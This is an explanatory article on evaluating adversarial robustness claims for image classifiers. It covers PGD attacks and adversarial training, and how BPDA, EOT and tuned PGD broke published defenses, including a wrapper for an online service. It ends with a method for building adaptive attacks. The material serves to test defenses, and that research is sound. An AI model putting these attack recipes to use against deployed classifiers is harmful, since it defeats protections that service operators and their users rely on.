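# Adversarial training with early stopping, and adaptive attacks, as checks on robustness claims

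## What a robustness claim says, and two ways it can fail

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Research on it took shape around 2013, when researchers found that a neural network could label a photograph correctly but give it a different label, with high confidence, after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly found the evaluations behind these defenses incorrect or incomplete.

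Two fairly simple checks overturned a large share of robustness claims. One is to attack the defense with a method designed for it. The other is to compare the defense with plain adversarial training, after tuning that method and choosing when to stop it with the same care. Adversarial training is an older method that trains the network on altered inputs instead of clean ones.

### The terms of a claim

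An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong output. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this formally for a classifier that scores every class and chooses the one with the highest score. When the classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, another input z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a different class, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is a valid input, which for an image means that every pixel value is within the permitted range.

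The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, for a total of 3,072 values. In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited outsiders to attack a network they had trained and let them change each value independently by up to 8. Researchers write this budget as 8/255. Distance here means the largest change to any single value (the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm), so changing one value by 8 uses as much of the budget as changing all 3,072 by 8.

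A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and the budget, or how far the input may change. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense, since a robustness claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. Someone who fools a network with changes of 20/255 has learned something useful, but has not broken a defense claimed to be safe at 8/255.

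Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model, its weights and the defense. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a design must stay secure even when all of it is public except a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as a key.

Real attackers have no reason to limit their changes to 8 per pixel value, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

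Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The top-ranked entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

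### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A classifier with two inputs and weights w = (2, −1) computes the score w·x and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For x = (1, 0.5), whose true label is +1, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is correct.

An attacker with budget ε can move each input up or down by at most ε and wants the score as low as possible. Lowering the first input by ε lowers the score by 2ε, and raising the second input by ε lowers it by another ε because that input's weight is negative. The worst change is therefore (−ε, +ε), which lowers the score by 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.3 the attacker reaches (0.7, 0.8), where the score is 0.6 and the answer is still right. At ε = 0.6 the attacker reaches (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.5, where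 3ε equals the original score of 1.5.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the combined effect of many small changes. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift its score by up to εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each one is tiny, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. In one experiment, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under the worst change at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

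The two-input classifier also shows how a careless test can miss a failure. The calculation proves that the classifier is not robust at x when ε = 0.6. An attacker who changed only the first input could lower the score only to 0.3, and would conclude that the answer was safe. An attacker who tried random changes, spread evenly over the allowed square, would succeed about once in 64 tries.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

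A robustness claim covers every change within the budget, but an attack tries only some of them. For a CIFAR-10 image with no very dark or very bright pixels, whole-number changes of up to 8 in either direction give 17 options for each of the 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3,780 allowed images, which is too many to check. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that test image. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it, and the evaluation counts the image as robust in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

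Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the gap in terms of the loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. The true adversarial risk of a network with weights θ is

L(θ) = E [ max ℓ(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

which is the average, over images x with labels y, of the worst loss within the budget. What a paper reports is

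L̂(θ, f) = E [ ℓ(θ, f(x), y) ],

where f(x) is the altered image that one particular attack f produced. Since f(x) is one of the candidates in the maximum, L̂ can never exceed L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂, the network's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test error has no such bias: the estimate scatters around the true value, and more test images narrow the scatter. More test images do nothing about obscurity. For that one needs a better attack.

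The robust accuracy measured for the network from the CIFAR-10 contest varied with the attack, even though the weights stayed the same. Madry and colleagues list 55.55% under a one-step attack and 47.04% under a 20-step attack. Ten random restarts of the 20-step attack lowered the figure to 45.21%, and the best attack on their list lowered it to 44.71%. Croce and Hein later got 44.04% with a fixed suite of four attacks.

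A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no allowed change alters the label. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives exact values for some small networks, with either such a proof or an adversarial example for every test image. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with both bounds at 8/255. A proof covers 32.24% of the test images and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, so the true robust accuracy is between those figures. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Proofs of this kind often become intractable for larger networks, and the evidence for most defenses consists of failed attacks.

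### Projected gradient descent

The attack behind most of these numbers is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It replaces blind search with hill climbing on the loss:

1. Start from a random point x₀ inside the allowed region around the original image x.
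2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value this tells whether an increase or a decrease makes the network's answer worse.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and likewise any value outside the valid pixel range.
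5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and give the final image to the classifier.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ),

where L now stands for the loss on a single image and Proj for the clipping. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For a linear classifier the signs are the same everywhere, so one step of size ε from x itself finds the exact worst case. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and several short steps do better than a long one. The single-step version, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step attack that left the contest network at 55.55%.

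To test how well PGD works, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with none far above the rest. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. Their experiments covered only networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so the conjecture may not hold for a defense that distorts the gradients PGD follows.

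### Training on the attack

PGD adversarial training puts this attack inside the training procedure. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ ranges over all changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst change to this image for the present weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even the worst change does little harm. For a linear classifier the inner problem needs no search, since the worst change just subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin of the correct answer. For a deep network PGD supplies an approximate solution.

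For each batch of training images, the method runs PGD on every image against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. This might not reduce the min-max objective, because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, implies that the gradient at the exact worst-case δ gives a direction that reduces the objective if the function is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely on their observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

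Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another of each, so a batch needs about eight times as many passes as in ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered the wide network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples instead reduces the computation, but at this ε the networks learned to handle those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

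In return, the network in the paper kept a robust accuracy of 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. The drop illustrates, on a small scale, why Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but it has held up. The contest network, trained the same way, scored three points lower on Croce and Hein's much broader test than under 20-step PGD. That durability makes plain PGD training the natural baseline for newer methods.

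### Weak attacks and weak baselines

A paper on a new defense usually claims that the network keeps a certain robust accuracy and that the new method is the reason it outperforms its predecessors. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

A reported robust accuracy is too high if the attack used to measure it was weak. PixelDefend, a defense that processes an image before it reaches the classifier, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under the kind of evaluation its inventors used. A stronger attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced this to less than 10%. Researchers can check for this failure with an adaptive attack, which they design to defeat a specific defense using knowledge of how it works. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defense. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a set is never enough to test a new kind of defense, because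 researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defenses. For example, some defenses have obfuscated gradients, which send PGD in useless directions even though adversarial examples still exist.

A defense may survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences. Almost all of the inventors had already run an adaptive attack, but the team still got past every defense. A common mistake among the inventors was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

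Weak attacks distort rankings as well as scores. Feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 47.04% for the older contest network. Under Croce and Hein's attack suite, feature scattering scored 36.64%, below the contest network's 44.04%.

If the baseline is weak, an improvement in robustness may be measured correctly but credited to the wrong method. TRADES, another 2019 variant, adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its reported robust error against PGD at 8/255 was 43.4%, eight points lower than the 51.4% from plain PGD training run to the end of its schedule. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reran the plain method but kept the best saved copy of the network instead of the last one, a practice called early stopping. This reduced its robust error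 to 43.2%, about the same as that of TRADES.

A stronger attack would not have shown how much of TRADES's lead over the contest network came from its penalty and how much from when each team stopped training. In Croce and Hein's tests, TRADES still has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points above the contest network, so the lead between the two finished networks is real. Separating the two causes requires training the older method again with the same network size, data and freedom to choose when to stop.

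## Defenses that hide the gradient

Obfuscated gradients can stop PGD, and most other attacks commonly run against new defenses, without making the network robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term and described three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large during backpropagation through a very long computation. The older, broader term "gradient masking" also covers networks that develop misleading gradients during training, without any component designed to cause them.

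### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Many defenses put a processing step g in front of a trained classifier f, so the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). The step might compress the image or round its pixel values to try to remove small malicious changes. The output of g has to stay close to x, or f would no longer classify ordinary images correctly.

Rounding shows how such a step stops PGD. Take the two-input classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1) and the input (1, 0.5), and let g round each input to the nearest tenth. The score is still 1.5. If an attacker lowers the first input from 1 to 0.99, g rounds it back to 1 and the score does not change. Because small changes like this leave the output of g the same, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the midpoints between tenths, where the output jumps and no derivative exists. By the chain rule, the gradient of the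 whole function is the gradient of f multiplied by the derivative of g, so it is zero too. PGD moves each input according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, gets around this. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, which computes the output. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that resembles it. Since g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient at a point x̂ then becomes

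∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

In the example, f has the gradient (2, −1) everywhere, so an attacker who wants a lower score moves the first input down and the second up. With steps of 0.04, the first step leads to (0.96, 0.54), which g rounds back to (1, 0.5), and the score stays at 1.5. The second step leads to (0.92, 0.58), which g rounds to (0.9, 0.6), and the score drops to 1.2. After 15 steps the attacker is at (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. The classifier fails at budgets above 0.55 with rounding, compared with 0.5 without it, so the defense added a little robustness but made the classifier appear much more robust under plain PGD.

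BPDA also works on a step in the middle of a network, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function that behaves similarly. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. The real step has to stay in place on the forward pass, with the differentiable replacement used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defense and failed completely against another.

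### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defenses randomly resize the image or switch off parts of the network before classifying the image. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of these random choices but not which choice the defense will make next, so a gradient computed from one run may help the attack only on that run.

The repair is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If the defense applies a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, the attacker optimizes the average output over T instead of the output of one run. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

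∇ₓ E [ f(t(x)) ] = E [ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where the sum runs over k transformations t₁ to tₖ that the attacker samples anew at each step.

The number of samples matters because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is +1 and single samples are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. One sample then has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 10 samples has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and the average of 100 samples less than 0.05% of the time. An attack that uses one sample per step can therefore fail against a defense that the same attack would break with more samples.

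### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Purification defenses are meant to restore a clean image before classification, often through a long series of small corrections. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to differentiate through every correction. Over 100 corrections, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 each time would shrink it to about 0.003% of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.1 each time would increase it almost 14,000-fold.

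The attacker can sometimes avoid the long computation by changing variables. Suppose that g moves every image to the nearest member of some set of natural-looking images, and that a differentiable function h produces members of that set from an input z. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), because h(z) is already in the set. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, using the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not pass through g. Another option is BPDA, in which the attacker runs g on the forward pass and treats it as the identity function on the backward pass.

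### Ten detectors

The first large test of this problem came a year before the problem had a name. Several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, and evaded them all. Seven of the ten had no public code, so they rebuilt those.

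They began with an attack that ignored the detector. For a chosen wrong class t, it looks for an image x′ close to the original x by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where Z stands for the logits, the scores that a network assigns to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. The second term falls as class t overtakes its rivals, κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants, and c balances the two terms. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against this attack than their inventors had believed. One that examined the network's inner layers had caught 99% of the examples made by simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

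Next they gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and wrote a separate loss function for each. When the detector was a second neural network, they merged it with the classifier into a single network with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the merged network output whenever the detector flagged an image. The ordinary attack on the merged network succeeded every time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average distance between the original and the altered image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

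The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off random units of a network. It ran the network 30 times and rejected the image if the outputs varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner traced this to their own loss function. They had computed the variation from probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c balanced the terms and gradient descent made little progress. They then sampled several random versions of the network, held them fixed, and minimized the sum of their losses, which is the idea behind EOT. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

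Even so, the dropout detector forced the attacker to use about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, though the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only detector they had not broken completely. Other detectors seemed to work because of quirks in the data. One looked for unusual statistical components in the image. It did well on MNIST because the border of a digit image is almost always black and a typical attack brightens it slightly, but on CIFAR-10 it found no difference between clean and adversarial images.

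### Nine defenses from one conference

To measure how common obfuscated gradients were without selecting for weak defenses, Athalye and colleagues examined every defense at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof of it. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood adaptive attacks, but seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had set.

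| Defense | Test data | What hid the gradient | Robust accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
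| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | Nothing | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the budgets vary. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier. Thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the methods alone.

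Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Gradients cannot pass through these jumps, so its inventors designed a special attack and trained against it. They reported a robust accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA, with a gradual ramp in place of each jump, lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding does considerably better than 30%, so adding the encoding made adversarial training worse, because the network had learned to handle only the weak attack used in its training.

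Random resizing and padding scales a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. The defense's inventors attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids trying every combination by drawing a fresh sample at each step. It lowered the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted only images that fooled the network in all ten runs.

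Stochastic activation pruning drops neurons at random but is more likely to keep those with large outputs. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step. Taking ten gradient samples per step was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%. The local intrinsic dimensionality method was proposed by its inventors as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Athalye and colleagues defeated it without designing an attack for it. They made examples that the classifier misjudged with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

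Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic digits, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs and found adversarial examples among the images it can produce. A perfect version of the defense would have left these examples unchanged, but the real version finds the closest image only approximately, so it shifted them slightly and often made them harmless. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The defense's success on the other 55% depends on its imperfect search, which is a weak reason to expect that success to last.

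Adversarial training's robustness claim held up in the study. The attacks fooled the network on some images, but no more often than the original paper had led readers to expect. Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found the method hard to apply at ImageNet scale, and that training against perturbations bounded under one measure of distance gives only limited protection against those bounded under others. The claim for cascade adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation and takes many of its adversarial examples from another network, also held, because its inventors had used a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, where plain PGD training keeps more than 70%.

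### Adversarial logit pairing

The question of ImageNet scale led to a case in which nobody had built an obstacle into the network. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied PGD training to ImageNet and added a penalty when the network gave different logits to a clean image and its altered version. They minimized

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ L( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) ),

where J is the loss for adversarial training, xᵢ and x̃ᵢ are the clean and altered versions of the i-th of m images, f gives the logits, L is the squared distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At a budget of 16/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

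These figures came from targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong class. The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. They could therefore move at most 20/255 in total, barely more than the budget, which left little chance to recover from a poor starting direction.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) downloaded the released network and first raised the number of PGD steps in the inventors' evaluation code from 20 to 100, which sharply reduced accuracy. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images sometimes showed a bumpier surface than for an ordinary network, but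 PGD still found adversarial examples when given more steps.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different networks, which they had not released. The re-measurement therefore refutes the claim that the released network is robust. It also casts strong doubt on the published 27.9%, but does not test it directly.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) extended the test to more datasets and to two similar methods that need less computation. They also attacked a second released network, which the method's inventors had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. They kept PGD as the attack but changed the step size, the number of steps, and the number of random restarts.

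| Network | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | Same, with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Logit squeezing, which is related to logit pairing but takes less compute, penalizes large logits and uses no adversarial examples in training. On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255, and the strongest took 200 steps of 50/255 from 10,000 starting points. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255, and then added 100 restarts. The logit-pairing network looked better than adversarial training under the default attack but was far behind it under the strongest.

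BPDA and EOT would not have helped against these networks, which have no step for BPDA to replace and no randomness for EOT to average over. The attack needed more steps and more starting points. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

Logit pairing still had some benefit when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% for networks trained on half clean and half altered images, the mixture Kannan and colleagues had used. Training on altered images alone reached 16.3%, and adding pairing raised that by only 0.2 points while lowering clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST, pairing lowered the corresponding robust accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real robustness or leftover distortion of the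 loss surface. Either way, the mixed training was a weak baseline on Tiny ImageNet, and training on altered images alone could provide much of what pairing added to it.

### A line of code

Defenses continued to hide gradients after researchers knew about the problem. Hidden gradients contributed to some of the failures among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020, and they can also come from a programming mistake. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defense accepted at the 2024 meeting of IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. He traced clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%.

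The inventors responded with a new component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in it and changed one more line, which brought the robust accuracy below the baseline. A third version's robust accuracy fell to 0% when he disabled one line during the attack. The inventors then undid many of their changes and added more components. He broke that version by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

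These repairs required no new attack method, only someone who doubted the number and read the code. A patched defense needs a fresh evaluation because a revision can block the previous attack without making the network robust, as each one did here.

### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend, the purifier in the ICLR study, used a generative model to replace an input with a nearby image that was more probable. Its inventors had dismissed an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradient to vanish and the attack to require too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems, and PixelDefend added no robustness to a network that already had adversarial training.

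Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The purifier adds random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's change, then removes the noise. This combines two of the obstacles, because the output is random and the exact gradient has to pass back through a long chain of steps. An attacker has to average over the noise and find a usable gradient through or around the chain. An evaluation that does only one of these, or takes very few noise samples to save computation, can overstate robustness for the same reasons as the evaluations of 2018. High robust accuracy for a diffusion purifier can be compared with the figure for adversarial training only if the attack dealt with both obstacles.

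### Misleading the attacker on purpose

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) present a defense explicitly meant to give attackers a misleading signal. They consider a black-box attacker, who cannot see the network's weights and can only send images to an online service and read the probabilities it returns. Such an attacker either estimates the gradient from small changes in those probabilities or tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help. Square Attack uses the second method, changing random square patches of the image and keeping a change if it lowers the network's confidence in its answer.

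The defense, Gradient Confusion, leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities before the service returns them. Let f(x) be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, which the attacker wants to close, and let f̃(x) be the same gap in the altered answers. The defense looks for altered probabilities that make

⟨ ∇ₓ f(x), ∇ₓ f̃(x) ⟩

as small as possible, ideally negative, so that the attacker's estimate points away from the useful direction. It limits the size of the alteration and always leaves the most probable class in first place, so clean accuracy does not change. Finding the exact optimum is too hard, and the method uses an approximation.

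With a limit of 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 99.38% to 30.71% under the max norm and from 87.76% to 4.15% under Euclidean distance. It had the lowest attack success rate for five of the six attack variants on that dataset. It also adds about 15% to the time per answer and makes the probabilities less trustworthy for honest users.

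These results measure how hard it is to find adversarial examples. On the undefended network, Square Attack had found them in 99.38% of attempts. Since the wrapper never changes the winning class, every one of those examples still fools the defended service. The wrapper therefore doesn't hinder an attacker who obtains them elsewhere, for instance from a copy of the classifier. It also doesn't hinder attacks that read only the winning class. Such attacks usually need more queries, which is why Javeri and colleagues concentrate on attacks that use the probabilities.

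The defense also misdirects the attacker only partly. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered answers ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and an attacker goes the wrong way only when the angle exceeds 90°. Two gradients that are 50° apart disagree about whether a very small step in a random direction helps in 50/180, or 28%, of cases, and the attacker can make up for these errors with more queries. Athalye and colleagues had argued that slowing an attack does not make a defense more robust, and that a threat model should not limit the attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. A service that charges for queries or blocks heavy users has some reason to count the delay as protection, but 1,000 queries is a low limit on which to base the claim.

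Javeri and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on one ImageNet network, using two variants of Square Attack that they built. One used EOT, averaging ten outputs, and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other used a method called Pendulum, which reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. Plain Square Attack under the max norm had succeeded on 33.83% against the same network and defense, so if the variants used the same norm, adapting the attack made it weaker.

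The choice of attacks explains why. EOT averages out randomness, but Gradient Confusion has none, so repeated queries with the same image return the same answer. Pendulum suits defenses that make the loss rise and fall in a regular pattern. Javeri and colleagues themselves point out that averaging cannot remove a fixed bias, which is a good reason to test the defense with a different method. An attack built for this defense would start from the winning class, which the defense leaves unchanged, or would try to estimate the bias and correct for it.

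## How an adaptive attack is built

Javeri and colleagues called their tests of Gradient Confusion adaptive, but took the methods from attacks on defenses with different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same practice six years earlier in their study of thirteen defenses. They also reported their hypotheses and failed attempts, which earlier attack papers had mostly left out.

They selected defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defense on their initial list, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. However, the list is not a random sample, so breaking all thirteen defenses does not give a failure rate for published defenses in general.

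Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is generous for the thirteen defenses on their own list, since their case reports name four papers without an adaptive evaluation. The code for one of those four did approximate the gradient through its non-differentiable layers. The other nine teams had made a real attempt at an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the literature encouraged the reuse of old attacks by printing only the final, successful attack, which readers could copy without learning how it was developed.

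### From a suspicion to an attack

Tramèr and colleagues began work on each defense by reading its paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable. Often a reported number looked wrong. One defense, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give all those grey images the same label, so it can be right on only one class in ten. The attack used to measure the 40% must therefore have missed adversarial examples.

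Next they read the code, which all thirteen teams had published or supplied on request, and in this case they found the cause there. The program applied a squashing function to each network's output, took a logarithm, converted the result to probabilities and took another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradient.

After forming a hypothesis, they wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimize, chose a method to optimize it, and looked at how the attack failed. They used each failure to form a new hypothesis and repeated the process. For the defense based on error-correcting codes, they removed the squashing function and the first logarithm and switched to a loss based on the raw scores, which reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20% at 8/255. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

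Tramèr and colleagues distilled seven themes from this work, numbered T0 to T6:

- T0, strive for simplicity. Start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add parts only when it fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug.
- T1, attack the full defense, or a function close to it. If a defense compresses the image before classifying it, the attack should compute gradients through the compression too.
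- T2, find the parts that matter. One defense combined four terms into a score for each class, but only one term varied much between classes, and attacking that term was enough.
- T3, change the objective if another is easier. An attacker can aim for one wrong class at a time and keep the best result (a multi-targeted attack), or make the network's internal values match those of a real image from another class (a feature adversary).
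- T4, use a consistent loss, one whose value rises only when the attack gets stronger.
- T5, try different optimizers and settings. This includes more steps, more restarts, and methods that use no gradients.
- T6, when combining a defense with adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack.

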